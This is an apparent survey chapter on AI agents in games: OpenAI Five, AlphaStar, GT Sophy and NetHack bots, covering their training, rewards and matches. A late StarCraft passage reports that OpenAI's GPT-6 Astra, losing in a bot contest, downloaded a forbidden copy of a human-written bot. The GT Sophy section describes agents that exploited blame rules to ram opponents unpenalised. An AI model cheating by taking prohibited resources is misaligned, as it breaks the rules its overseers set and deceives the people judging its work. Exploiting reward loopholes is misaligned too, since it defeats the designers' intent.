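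Rerun shows that surgery saved training time but lowered the network's final skill. Retraining for two months after each of the twenty major changes would have taken 40 months, although the team admits that it would have made fewer changes in that case. But the network that had been through surgery levelled off at a lower skill than Rerun, which was trained from scratch. The 150 petaflop/s-days also exclude the ten months of trial and error that produced the final design. Brooks wanted researchers to count this kind of hidden work.

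The order of the changes also mattered. Divine Rapier is a powerful item that drops when its owner dies, and either team can then pick it up. OpenAI Five first encountered it late in training and had no trouble. In the later experiment, the researchers included it from the start. The agents got worse as they began to use it and improved again only when the researchers banned it. By introducing the item late, the original project had therefore accidentally given the agent a helpful curriculum. The researchers suspect that the item made rewards too unpredictable for agents whose team spirit was still below 1.

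### Matches against people

A version of the agent first beat OpenAI's own scripted player in April 2018. By August, OpenAI Five could beat a team of former professionals and commentators, but it lost the third game, for which the audience chose its heroes. OpenAI (2018) reported that the agent's predicted chance of winning was 2.9% before that game began. In the other games, it chose its heroes with a search much like a chess program's, evaluating each possible pair of teams by the network's predicted chance of winning.

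Later that month, the agent lost to the professional team paiN Gaming and to a group of Chinese stars at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI then continued training until the agent had used eight times as much computation. On April 13, 2019, it beat OG, the world champions, 2–0 in games lasting 38 and 21 minutes.

The following week, OpenAI let the public play against the agent for four days. The agent won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. In 3,140 of those wins, the human team abandoned the game, sometimes right after choosing heroes. Excluding those games, the agent still won 99.0%.

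Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. Berner and colleagues don't explain how, but the agent's earlier losses offer some clues. It did badly with heroes that did not suit it. Early versions also relied on winning large fights at the start, and fell behind if their opponents avoided those fights and collected gold instead. The paper lists 24 major games, in which the agent's five losses all lasted more than 35 minutes and 16 of its 19 wins ended within 32. This is only suggestive, because closely matched games tend to last longer anyway. Some players in the Reddit session thought the agent was also weak against split-pushing, in which a team avoids a large fight by attacking buildings in different places at once.

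### What carried over

OpenAI had expected to need new kinds of algorithms for a game this long, but concluded that it had mainly needed scale. This supports Sutton's argument about learning, though the designers also supplied a detailed reward, a structured description of the game and scripts for the parts the system did not learn.

The agent had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but when OpenAI replaced some of the copies with people, the remaining ones still cooperated. The evidence for this is mostly an exhibition game and comments from testers, including a commentator who was touched that her computer teammate had sacrificed itself for her.

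OpenAI used the same training software to teach a robotic hand to turn a block, first in simulation and then on a real robot. Randomising the practice conditions helped in both projects, but the robot did not use the Dota 2 network, and OpenAI did not try that network on another game. Even new versions of Dota 2 required more training, which the agent's developers gave as the main reason for not keeping it available to the public.

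## StarCraft II: human replays, leagues and interface limits

OpenAI Five started from random play and learned from a detailed reward. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, instead started by learning to imitate human players from nearly a million of their games. In 2019 it reached the top league with no scripts making decisions for it.

In StarCraft II, two players each start with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather the resources needed for buildings, fighting units and research. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which differ enough that each needs its own strategies. As in Dota 2, much of the map is hidden, so players have to scout.

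### Scripted players

StarCraft II comes with a scripted opponent that plays by the same rules as a person up to its "elite" setting. Higher settings let it see the whole map or collect resources faster, so it is harder to beat even though its decisions are no better.

Researchers and hobbyists wrote better scripts for StarCraft: Brood War, a 1998 expansion of the original game. A programming interface released in 2009 let their programs, known as bots, play the game directly, and yearly competitions began in 2010. *StarCraft AI Competitions, Bots and Tournament Manager Software*, by Čertický, Churchill and colleagues, describes 15 bots active around 2017. All 15 used hand-written rules, and only a minority also used machine learning.

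ZZZKBot won two of the three main competitions in 2017. It chose among four early attacks using its record of wins and losses against each opponent, and controlled its units with rules based on expert knowledge. In one competition of 41,580 games, a bot called Iron, which did not learn between games, led for most of the two weeks, but ZZZKBot and another bot that learned from its own results overtook it near the end.

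Most bots picked a plan at the start and kept to it whatever the opponent did. One human player gained time to prepare an attack by running a single small unit in front of a bot's army, which followed it all over the map. At a 2017 event, a mid-level amateur lost to three bots, but the professional Byung-Gu Song beat all three.

The competition at the AIIDE conference has published every entry's code since 2011, so developers can build on each other's work. More than ten bots are based on UAlbertaBot, including *Steamhammer*, which has a new version for the 2026 contest. MIT Technology Review's *An old fashioned AI has won a StarCraft shootout* reported that older approaches could still win the competition.

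Other teams replaced scripts piece by piece. Facebook AI Research's *Hello, Github!* (2018) describes CherryPi, a bot whose hand-written modules could be replaced by learned ones. CherryPi came second at AIIDE in 2018. Tencent's StarCraft II bot used a controller to direct several lower-level routines, as the technology site TNW explained, and beat the built-in script at its cheating levels.

### Imitating 971,000 games

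*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar's training in detail. AlphaStar observed the game through an overview map and a list of visible units with their properties. For each action, the network chose what to do, which units should do it, where, and when to look at the game again. This gave it about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step.

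Training began with behaviour cloning on 971,000 recorded games, or replays, by players in the top 22%. Given the situation in a replay, the network assigned a probability p to the action the player took, and training reduced the penalty −log p. If the player built a worker, for example, the penalty was 2.3 if the network had given that action a probability of 0.1, but only 0.7 if it had given it 0.5.

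The network also received a summary of each player's strategy, called z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units in order and everything the player built or researched during the game. With z as an input, one network could learn many distinct strategies. The researchers blanked out z 10% of the time so that the network also learned to play without a given plan. They then trained the network further on 16,000 wins by very strong players.

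Cloning alone produced agents with an average rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, the game's official online service. That was above 84% of players, but only a little above 3,500, the minimum rating for players in the main set of replays.

After cloning, a network with a basic design never beat the elite script. The researchers added a way to schedule the next action, a part that selects units from a list, a part that relates units to each other, and connections that place unit information on the map. With all four additions, the network won 87% of its games against the script. This supports Brooks's point about the human work that goes into a network's design.

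### Rewards for winning and for following a human plan

The agents then improved through reinforcement learning. The main reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, without discounting. Each game involved thousands of actions, which made good strategies hard to discover. For example, an agent that had learned to fight with ground units would do worse when it first built aircraft, so it would probably abandon them before learning to use them well.

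The researchers therefore kept using human data throughout training. They penalised each agent when its action probabilities moved away from those of the cloned network. In some games, they also gave the agent a strategy z from a human replay and a *pseudo-reward* for following that strategy.

One pseudo-reward depended on the edit distance between the human build order and the agent's, which is the number of insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If the human order is supply depot, barracks, refinery, factory, and the agent builds a second barracks instead of the factory, the distance is 1. The other pseudo-reward counted the differences between the lists of everything the human and the agent had built or researched. Each type was active a quarter of the time. In the final test against people, the agents chose their own strategies.

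Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data in shorter training runs on one map, with both players as Protoss. The rating scale starts at 0, which is the rating of a player that never acts.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in script, "very easy" | 418 |
| Built-in script, "elite" | 603 |
| Cloning only | 936 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1,020 |
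| The same, with the penalty for departing from the cloned network | 1,400 |
| The same, with human strategies to follow as well | 1,540 |

Without human data, the agent was weaker than the easiest scripted opponent. When it started from a network cloned from human play but used no human data after that, reinforcement learning added only 84 points. Most of the improvement came from making the agents stay close to human play during training.

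AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, did better without human games. But StarCraft II is much harder to explore than Go, and the StarCraft II team did not report whether a far longer run without replays would catch up. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka and Schmid later trained an agent for a simpler strategy game without cloning.

AlphaStar's designers also used their knowledge of StarCraft to choose what z should contain. Unlike OpenAI's team, they did not have to decide how many points a tower was worth, but they depended on a huge supply of replays from skilled players, which many games don't have.

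During training, the value network used both players' observations to estimate who would win, including information the agent itself could not see. In a test against fixed opponents, this raised the agent's win rate from 22% to 82%. The finished agent still could not see hidden units, because it did not use the value network when it played.

### A league of opponents

In a non-transitive game, the forgetting that OpenAI tried to prevent in Dota 2 can keep an agent trained by self-play cycling through the same strategies. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game non-transitive if strategy A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case, and StarCraft's units have similar strengths and weaknesses.

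AlphaStar trained in a *league*, a growing collection of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. For many games, the program picked an opponent with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)ᵖ

Here x is the agent's chance of beating that opponent, and p controls how strongly the program prefers difficult ones. Agents that were struggling used x(1 − x) instead, which favours opponents of about the same strength. With p set to 2 and three invented opponents, the choices would be:

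| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal choice | Favouring hard opponents | Favouring similar opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 21% |
| 50% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 10% | 33% | 76% | 21% |

The league had a *main agent* for each race, trained to beat all opponents. About a third of its games were ordinary self-play, and most of the rest were against opponents from the league. Each race also had a *main exploiter*, trained only to find weaknesses in the main agents, and two *league exploiters*, trained to find strategies that no agent in the league could beat.

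When a main exploiter beat the main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the program added a frozen copy of it to the league and reset the exploiter to the cloned network so that it could look for a different weakness. The program never reset the main agents. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws, even if their strategies would not beat everyone.

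In the shorter experiments, main agents training without exploiters reached a rating of 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Simple self-play also produced a high rating, 1,519, but its agents won on average only 46% of games against the past version that beat them most often. Mixing self-play with games against opponents chosen for their difficulty raised that figure to 71%. So the league helped partly by keeping agents able to beat old strategies, an ability that a single strength rating can fail to show.

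### Camera, speed and delay

AlphaStar became widely known in January 2019, when DeepMind showed matches from the previous month against two professionals, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz. The agent had won all ten games. Critics objected that it controlled its units faster and more precisely than people could, and that it did not have to move a camera around the map as human players do. Wünsch had also played a race he did not use professionally. In a further game, an early version that had to move the camera lost to Komincz.

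DeepMind changed the conditions before testing AlphaStar on Battle.net:

| Condition | Matches shown in January | Battle.net test |
|---|---|---|
| View | No limited camera | A camera that the agent had to move |
| Actions | Looser limit | At most 22 in any five seconds |
| Races | One | All three |
| Maps | One | Four |

With the camera, the agent lost some information about enemy units outside its view and could take certain actions only within that view. In an experiment with cloned networks, the camera reduced the win rate against the elite script from 96% to 87%.

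The limit of 22 actions in five seconds allowed AlphaStar 264 actions a minute. Each could include selecting units, giving an order and choosing a target, so the game's counter could show up to 792. Moving the camera also counted as one action. For Terran on Battle.net, AlphaStar averaged more effective actions a minute than people did (183 compared with 174), but its peak was lower (571 compared with 873).

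We cannot tell from these figures whether the contest was fair. A program can place every action exactly, without the mistakes a person makes. AlphaStar could also select groups of units anywhere on the map more flexibly than people can. Vinyals and colleagues accept that there is no agreed standard of fairness for such matches. Wünsch said the restricted agent felt fair and did not seem superhuman, but by then he was a member of the team and a co-author of the paper.

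AlphaStar also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between an observation and the resulting action. The agent decided in advance when to look again, typically after 370 milliseconds but sometimes after several seconds, so it could respond late to unexpected events.

In training, doubling the agent's action limit lowered its rating from 1,540 to 1,411, and removing the limit lowered it to 1,392. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that the faster agents spent more effort on perfecting small fights and less on learning varied strategies. But the ratings come from games between programs, so they don't measure how much extra speed would have helped against people.

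### The Battle.net results and their cost

At the end of training, each agent played 30 games anonymously against people who had agreed to take part in the experiment.

| Race | Rating after cloning | Final rating | Wins in final 30 games | Share of ranked players below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 | 99.76% |

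All three reached Grandmaster, the highest league, but Wünsch's own rating of about 6,336 was slightly above that of the strongest agent. Because the games were anonymous, opponents had little chance to study AlphaStar's habits, and the researchers note that the test did not directly measure how well it would cope with repeated play. Komincz said he could still spot weaknesses.

Training took 44 days. The league trained 12 agents at a time, each on 32 of Google's third-generation TPUs, or 384 in all. That comes to about 405,000 TPU-hours, not counting the CPUs that ran 16,000 simultaneous games for each agent. The finished agent could play on a single high-end consumer GPU.

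### Cheaper agents and the return to Brood War

*Mastering Real-Time Strategy Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the small number of projects that followed AlphaStar to engineering and computing costs. It shows that an agent for a simpler game can be trained within hours on one graphics processor. MichalOp's bachelor's project, *StarTrain*, used parts of AlphaStar's design in a StarCraft II network that could also be trained on one graphics processor.

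The open-source project DI-star came closer to the original. Its developers say, in a description on the software directory Ecosyste.ms, that they trained a Grandmaster-level agent, but the first agents they released played only Zerg against Zerg. The *‘AlphaStar’ directory*, a reading list on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, includes SCC and TStarBot-X, two 2020 projects that aimed for more efficient training, and *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), which studied reinforcement learning from recorded games alone.

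Learned programs have since reached the top of Brood War, where scripted ones had dominated. *Pluto* uses one neural network, trained by self-play, for all three races. Its developer says it has no scripted play, though it picks its opening from a list of named builds based on past results against each opponent. The project's description gives no training cost.

La Nación's *Pusieron un bot de GPT-6 Astra a jugar al StarCraft* (2026) describes StarSkirmish, Kai McPheeters's test in which language models get an hour to write a StarCraft bot in C++. In October 2026, McPheeters called Pluto the best StarCraft bot in the world. The models' bots had not yet overtaken those of expert programmers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared second place.

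During a separate contest that month, Astra struggled against the stronger opponents and downloaded a copy of Stardust, the top-rated bot written by a person. *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft* (Lane, 2026) also reported the incident. Entrants have long borrowed code in StarCraft AI competitions, but Stardust's developer forbids modified copies in them without his written consent, because near-copies of his previous bot flooded tournaments in 2018. McPheeters restored Astra's own code and let it continue. By the time La Nación published its report, Astra had beaten the other high-level bots, and only its match against Pluto was unfinished.

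## Gran Turismo: putting sportsmanship into the reward

GT Sophy, an agent for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo, had to beat some of the world's best players without pushing them off the road. The designers of the Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents accepted any legal way of winning, but motor racing also has rules of conduct, and human judges decide when a driver has broken them. Sony AI developed GT Sophy with the game's makers, Polyphony Digital. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its training.

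### Scripted drivers

A simple computer-controlled driver follows a stored racing line with a target speed for each point. It steers in proportion to the car's distance from the line, and extra rules cover braking for traffic and overtaking. The game's built-in drivers use *model predictive control*, as Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) report in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo 7*. This method repeatedly predicts where different sequences of steering and braking would take the car, and applies the first step of the best one.

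These drivers need no training, and designers can adjust them directly, but players soon learn their habits. Nair and Karim (2026) make the same complaint about scripted enemies in combat games in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*. Many racing games also use *rubber-banding*, which speeds up computer-controlled cars that fall behind the player and slows down those that get ahead. This keeps races close, but a player who drives well may never build a lead. The gaming site Game Rant wrote that perhaps GT Sophy's most important feature is that it can compete without such catch-up systems.

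### What GT Sophy observed and how it learned

GT Sophy received structured observations. A map gave it 60 points along each edge of the track and 60 along the centre line, covering about the next six seconds of driving. The game also supplied the car's speed, the load on each tyre, and the positions, velocities and accelerations of nearby cars. Ten times a second, the agent chose one number for steering and another for accelerating or braking.

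The training algorithm, QR-SAC, is an actor-critic method with a replay memory like DQN's. Reusing experience was valuable because Gran Turismo ran only on PlayStations and in real time. The critic uses 32 numbers to estimate the range of possible returns, instead of estimating only the average. For example, a very fast line through a corner might usually save a tenth of a second but occasionally end in the wall, and a single average would not show both outcomes. The agent still preferred actions with a high average return, but Wurman and colleagues found that without learning the whole range, it would not have beaten the best human lap on Lago Maggiore, one of its three tracks.

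The discount factor γ was 0.9896. At ten decisions a second, a reward 15 seconds away counts for about a fifth of its value, and a reward a minute away for about 0.002 of it. The result of a 20-minute race could therefore barely influence the driving at the start, so the designers rewarded what happened from moment to moment.

| Term | Reward at each step, before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or 0 while off course |
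| Leaving the track | −(time off course) × (speed)² |
| Touching a wall | −(time in contact) × (speed)² |
| Tyre slip | A penalty when tyres slide in a different direction from where they point |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, or a negative number for metres lost |
| Any collision | −1 |
| Hitting a car from behind | −(difference in velocity)² |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for contact that was more likely the agent's fault |

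The designers tuned each term's weight by hand, with different weights for each track. For the Circuit de la Sarthe, where cars exceed 300 km/h, they left out the tyre-slip term and multiplied time off course by speed instead of speed squared. They used the unsporting-collision term only for this track.

With a reward for progress alone, the agent could follow a fast car and collect plenty of reward without risking a pass. The passing term fixed this by adding reward for gaining ground on other cars. It subtracted just as much for losing ground, so the agent could not increase its total reward by repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car. This avoided the kind of loop that the CoastRunners boat got stuck in.

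### Why blame is hard to write as a rule

Race judges, called stewards, review incidents and decide who deserves a penalty. A penalised car has to slow to 100 km/h in certain parts of the track. The stewards accept some contact and consider the context, including how it affects each car's race. GT Sophy's observations included whether its car had touched another, but not whether a steward would have blamed it for the contact.

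Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) describes several attempts to solve this. The first agents received a penalty for every collision, including those their opponents caused. They sometimes braked or gave way when another car came near. As a demonstration, the researchers trained an agent with very large penalties, and it pulled over, waited for everyone to pass, and then drove on alone.

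The researchers then tried to penalise only collisions that were the agent's fault. They had too few labelled examples to train a network to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on their limited data and conversations with stewards. With every version, the agent found a way to hit other cars without a penalty. Just over a week before its first public event, it was ramming opponents and blocking them so aggressively that the test drivers said it would be thrown out.

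In the remaining week, the team switched to a small penalty for any contact plus larger penalties for clear cases of bad driving. The small penalty closed the loopholes, while the larger, more selective ones discouraged dangerous driving without making the agent overly cautious around other cars.

Later work suggests that these judgements are subjective. Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to compare pairs of agents on winning, obeying the rules and showing good sportsmanship. The people agreed with each other only 78.5% of the time.

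### One overtaking incident under different weights

A hypothetical incident shows how the size of the penalties changes the best way to drive. Lee and colleagues publish the reward weights for a later Gran Turismo agent, which earns 1 for each metre of progress and 3 for each metre gained on an opponent. It loses 6 for contact, plus 0.5 times the square of the difference in speed at contact.

Suppose the agent is close behind a car that will travel 90 metres in the next two seconds. The agent can stay behind, pass on the outside and cover 94 metres, or push through on the inside and cover 96. The outside pass has a one-in-ten chance of contact, while the inside pass makes it certain. Contact lasts for one step at a speed difference of 4 metres a second, so it costs 6 + 0.5 × 4² = 14. Before any penalty, the outside pass earns 94 + 3 × 4 = 106 and the push earns 96 + 3 × 6 = 114. Leaving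 out discounting and the other terms, the average rewards are:

| Plan | No collision penalty | Fixed penalty only | Both penalties | Both, 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 90 | 90 | **90** | **90** |
| Pass on the outside | 106 | 105.4 | **104.6** | **78** |
| Push through on the inside | 114 | 108 | **100** | **−166** |

With the published weights, the outside pass is best. If the penalties are 20 times as large, even a one-in-ten risk outweighs the benefit of passing, so the agent should stay behind. With no penalty, or only the fixed one, it should push. If the penalties depend on a rule for assigning blame, the rewards return to those in the first column whenever the rule fails to classify a push as the agent's fault.

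### Practice opponents and staged situations

The same reward could produce different driving, depending on which opponents the agent trained against. Sony AI found that agents trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions because they had seen too little variety. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned that being near another car usually led to a crash, so they kept away and raced poorly.

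Pure self-play was also unsuitable. A person may brake for a corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only against copies of itself then hits the car in front and gets a penalty. In chess or Go, by contrast, a player is never punished for an opponent's mistake. The researchers therefore trained the agent against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents from earlier experiments.

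Some skills rarely came up in practice. A whole race might offer no chance for a slingshot pass, in which a driver follows closely in another car's slipstream, where air resistance is lower, and then uses the extra speed to pull out and overtake. A retired professional-level Gran Turismo driver helped the team identify important situations on each track, and the team built training scenarios around them. In some scenarios, simple scripts kept the opponent on one side of the road so that the agent would learn to pass on the other. The program also restarted practice from moments just before the agent had lost control.

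The agent trained on all the scenarios throughout, instead of moving from easy ones to hard ones. Each batch of training data contained a fixed share from each scenario, because the agent tended to lose skills when random sampling left them out of the batches.

After a few hours of training, a time-trial agent could get around the track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in the comparison. It needed at least nine more days, and over 45,000 hours of driving in total, to gain the last few tenths of a second. Agents that raced in traffic trained for 7 to 12 days with 21 PlayStation 4 consoles, each running up to 20 cars. One Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or half of a newer A100, updated the networks. On a V100, training used about 170 to 290 GPU-hours, plus 3,500 to 6,000 console-hours. AlphaStar's league, for comparison, used about 405,000 TPU-hours.

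### The two races in 2021

On July 2, 2021, three top drivers tried to beat GT Sophy's lap times while watching a "ghost" of its car on the track.

| Track | Driver | Driver's best lap | GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dragon Trail Seaside | Emily Jones | 107.964 s | 106.417 s |
| Lago Maggiore | Valerio Gallo | 114.466 s | 114.249 s |
| Circuit de la Sarthe | Igor Fraga | 194.888 s | 193.080 s |

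Gallo improved to 114.181 seconds after seeing the agent's racing line. The agent reacted in about 25 milliseconds, far faster than a person, but versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still drove superhuman laps on Maggiore.

Four copies of GT Sophy then raced against four of Japan's best players. The agents won the first two races, but the third, at Sarthe, counted double, and the human team won overall by 86 points to 70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults:

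| What happened at Sarthe | Cause | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One car spun off | It switched in mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to a slower one for traffic | One larger network for both |
| Cars failed to catch the leaders despite faster solo laps | The agent relied on an input that showed only that a car was somewhere ahead, and had little practice at that distance | Remove the input and add chasing scenarios |
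| A car braked and let Tomoaki Yamanaka pass | Practice opponents had been too slow to attack from behind | Train stronger opponents |

The team made its main change to the collision penalties before this defeat. Afterwards it made only small changes to the reward and worked mostly on the agent's observations, network and practice.

In the rematch on October 21, GT Sophy took the top two places in every race and won by 104 points to 52. The stewards still gave its agents two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe, compared with one penalty and two warnings for the human team.

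Much of the work on sportsmanship took place outside the reward. The stewards advised on the rules. They and the test drivers rejected versions trained without some of the collision penalties as far too unsporting. Training produced thousands of saved policies that differed slightly in skill and behaviour. The team narrowed them down with automated tests, then a committee watched videos and test drivers raced against the finalists. For the crowded start at Sarthe, the team chose a gentler policy and wrote a rule that switched to a more competitive one after 2,100 metres.

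The agent remained weak at strategy. It overtook at the first opportunity on a straight, even when this left the other driver enough room to slipstream and retake the place. It also fought to pass cars that were about to slow down for a penalty. The steep discount may partly explain this, since it gives little weight to a place lost later.

### Driving from camera images

GT Sophy uses a map and an exact list of opponents, which would be hard to obtain in a real car. Vasco, Seno and colleagues replaced them with a camera view in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), where the agent drives alone on the track. They compared it with more than 130,000 human lap times in each test, and would call it superhuman only if it beat the fastest. Lee and colleagues report that it did, and they extended the method to races against other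 cars.

The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and measurements a car could make itself: its speed, acceleration, rotation and recent steering. It does not receive a map or the positions of other cars. During training, however, the critic receives both, much as AlphaStar's value network used both players' observations. When the critic lacked this information, the agent failed to finish first in most test races. The agent also needs memory, because opponents go out of view. A version without memory could not overtake anyone.

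The researchers started the agent last, behind 19 built-in drivers, and measured how far ahead of the next car it finished after four laps. They tested GT Sophy and a human world champion the same way.

| Track | Result for the camera-based agent |
|---|---|
| Tokyo Expressway | Larger winning margin than GT Sophy and the champion |
| Spa-Francorchamps | About equal to GT Sophy and ahead of the champion |
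| Sarthe | Ahead of most of the champion's results, but with more contact |

The raw image may have helped the camera-based agent in Tokyo, where the road is narrow. GT Sophy observes each opponent as a single point, while an image shows which way the car is facing and how wide a gap is. But the researchers had trained this version of GT Sophy only against built-in drivers, not the mixture of opponents used in 2021. The camera-based agent also never raced directly against the champion, and the researchers trained it for only one car on each track.

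### Fun as an objective

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) follows the agent into Gran Turismo 7:

| Release | What players received |
|---|---|
| February 2023 | A temporary mode on four circuits |
| Version 2.0, November 2023 | A permanent feature with over 340 cars on nine tracks |
| Version 2.1, March 2025 | Custom races with over 500 cars and a choice of 19 tracks |
| Version 3.0, December 2025 | Full race weekends and endurance races, in a paid $29.99 expansion |

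For the commercial versions, the agent had to handle far more cars than in 2021. The researchers found that a car's drivetrain, which determines which wheels the engine drives, was one of the most useful facts to supply, while its weight was less useful for predicting how it would behave. They also fed fixed facts about the car into the network separately from the changing race situation.

An opponent that beats world champions would leave most players far behind. Peter Wurman, who led the project, said the goal for version 2.1 was an "achievable, fun racing experience" for beginners as well as advanced players. Sony AI says it worked with Polyphony Digital to balance the agent's behaviour, but does not explain how it set the agent's strength. Alisa Devlic, one of the researchers, still described opponents that adjust to each player as a hope for the future.

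Residual-MPPI, an experimental method, can change the agent's driving style without retraining it, for example to make it more conservative. It adds model predictive control, the kind of control that the built-in drivers use, on top of the trained policy. It needed about 100 laps of data, compared with 80,000 for a method that trained an additional policy.

The reward has changed too. The version that Ma and colleagues list in 2025 penalizes sudden or repeated changes in steering. The designers also returned to judging blame, adding a complicated penalty based on an estimate of who caused a collision, but they kept a constant penalty for any contact. None of the terms measures whether a person enjoys the race.

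Sony has published the resources used for individual training runs but not for the whole project. The training figures leave out the work of engineers, test drivers and game designers. The team had access to more than 1,000 PlayStation 4s for its experiments, and later ran automated tests on a similar number to meet the game's release deadlines. Few studios could use a console maker's own machines like this.

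GT Sophy is therefore weak evidence that learned opponents are becoming normal in commercial games. Sony AI researcher Takuma Seno called it one of the first deep reinforcement learning agents to become a permanent part of a console game. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) also describes Ella, a computer-controlled teammate in the shooting game PUBG that responds to spoken requests. Ella's test on PCs ran from June 17 to July 1, 2026, and covered one map.

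## NetHack and Dark Souls: where hand-written bots beat trained networks

In 2021 a program with hand-written rules beat trained networks in a competition at NetHack, the dungeon game in which an agent used hallucination to collect its reward. In Dark Souls: Remastered, an action game from 2018, a script with only a few rules has beaten two standard learning algorithms. NetHack runs very fast, so an agent can practise for billions of steps, but games are long and many of the dangers are rare. Dark Souls runs only at normal speed, so an agent gets far less practice.

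### A new dungeon every game

A NetHack player has to descend through more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and carry it back to the surface. The game generates a new dungeon each time, so a memorised route is useless. A player whose character dies has to start again with a new one. Successful games last tens to hundreds of thousands of turns (Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues, *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, 2026), and a single mistake can end a game.

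Players have spent decades writing down how the game works, in guides and on a large wiki. Much of this lore would be hard to discover by trial and error. A floating eye, for example, never attacks, but a character who hits it with an ordinary weapon is usually paralysed for long enough to be killed by something else. Prayer can heal a badly wounded character, but it is dangerous to pray too often. A programmer can write the usual advice as one rule:

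```
if health is below 1/7 of its maximum
and the last prayer was over 1,000 turns ago: pray
```

A learner has to pray at the right moment by chance, and it gets few such moments in a game. It also has to learn that the prayer was why it was still alive hundreds of turns later.

### AutoAscend and the 2021 competition

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted the NetHack Challenge in 2021. Entrants could use hand-written rules, neural networks or both. The organisers, Hambro and colleagues, ranked programs by games won, then by median in-game score. No program came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the ranking. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports that the hand-written programs had more than four times the median score of the neural ones.

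The winner, AutoAscend, is an ordinary program that keeps track of the map, the monsters and the character's belongings. Its authors divided its play into routines, and urgent routines can interrupt less urgent ones. In a much simplified form:

```
in an emergency: pray, heal or escape
if a monster is near: choose how to fight it
if hungry and there is safe food: eat
if there is a useful item nearby: fetch it
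otherwise: work towards the next milestone
```

If a monster appears while the bot is walking to a staircase, the fighting routine takes over, and the walk resumes afterwards. The bot follows milestones through the early levels and a side branch of box-pushing puzzles before it goes deeper.

Rules suited NetHack because programmers could put players' written knowledge of the game directly into a bot. A rule about floating eyes works the first time the bot meets one, while a network may need many deaths to learn to avoid them. The competition lasted only a few months, so it is weak evidence against Sutton's claim about the long run.

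### Score and progress

NetHack's running score adds up gold, points for kills and 50 points for each new dungeon level, with larger bonuses only below level 20. Suppose one character hurries down to level 8 and dies with 100 points from kills and gold, for a score of 7 × 50 + 100 = 450. Another stays on the first three levels and earns 2,000 points from kills and gold, for a score of 2 × 50 + 2,000 = 2,100. The second character has almost five times the score but has seen much less of the dungeon.

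Depth alone is misleading too, because a weak character that hurries down will soon die. BALROG, a 2025 benchmark that tests language models on games, therefore bases its score on both the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level the character reached. It converts them into a percentage using records of human games.

The measures can rank the same agents differently. Cupiał and colleagues tested a small language model, Qwen-3.5-4B, with two sets of controls: single game commands, such as a step or a kick, and hand-written routines, such as exploring a level.

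| Agent | In-game score | BALROG progress | Deepest level, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commands, after reinforcement learning | 335 | 1.94% | 1.54 |
| Hand-written routines, no training | 216 | 1.49% | 2.45 |

The trained agent had a higher score and more BALROG progress, but the untrained one went deeper.

### Copying the bot

In *Dungeons and Data* (2022), Hambro and colleagues released recordings of 100,000 games played by AutoAscend, about 3 billion steps in total, so that researchers could train networks to imitate the bot.

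AutoAscend is hard to clone partly because the recordings contain the keys it pressed but not the routine it was running. On the same screen, it might walk left to explore or right to fetch an item. Piterbarg and colleagues modified the bot to record its routines, and networks that learned to predict the routine as well as the keys played better. But larger networks trained on more data did not catch up with AutoAscend.

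A cloned network can then improve through reinforcement learning, but it may also forget. Early in this training it rarely survives for long, so it practises mostly on the first few levels and can lose what it had learned about deeper ones. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, reduced this forgetting by keeping the network close to the clone, much as AlphaStar's designers had done. They raised the best in-game score for a neural agent playing a human Monk, a character who fights well without weapons, from about 5,000 to over 10,000. The result still depended on AutoAscend's hand-written rules, which had produced the games that the network copied.

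### Thirty billion steps without a teacher

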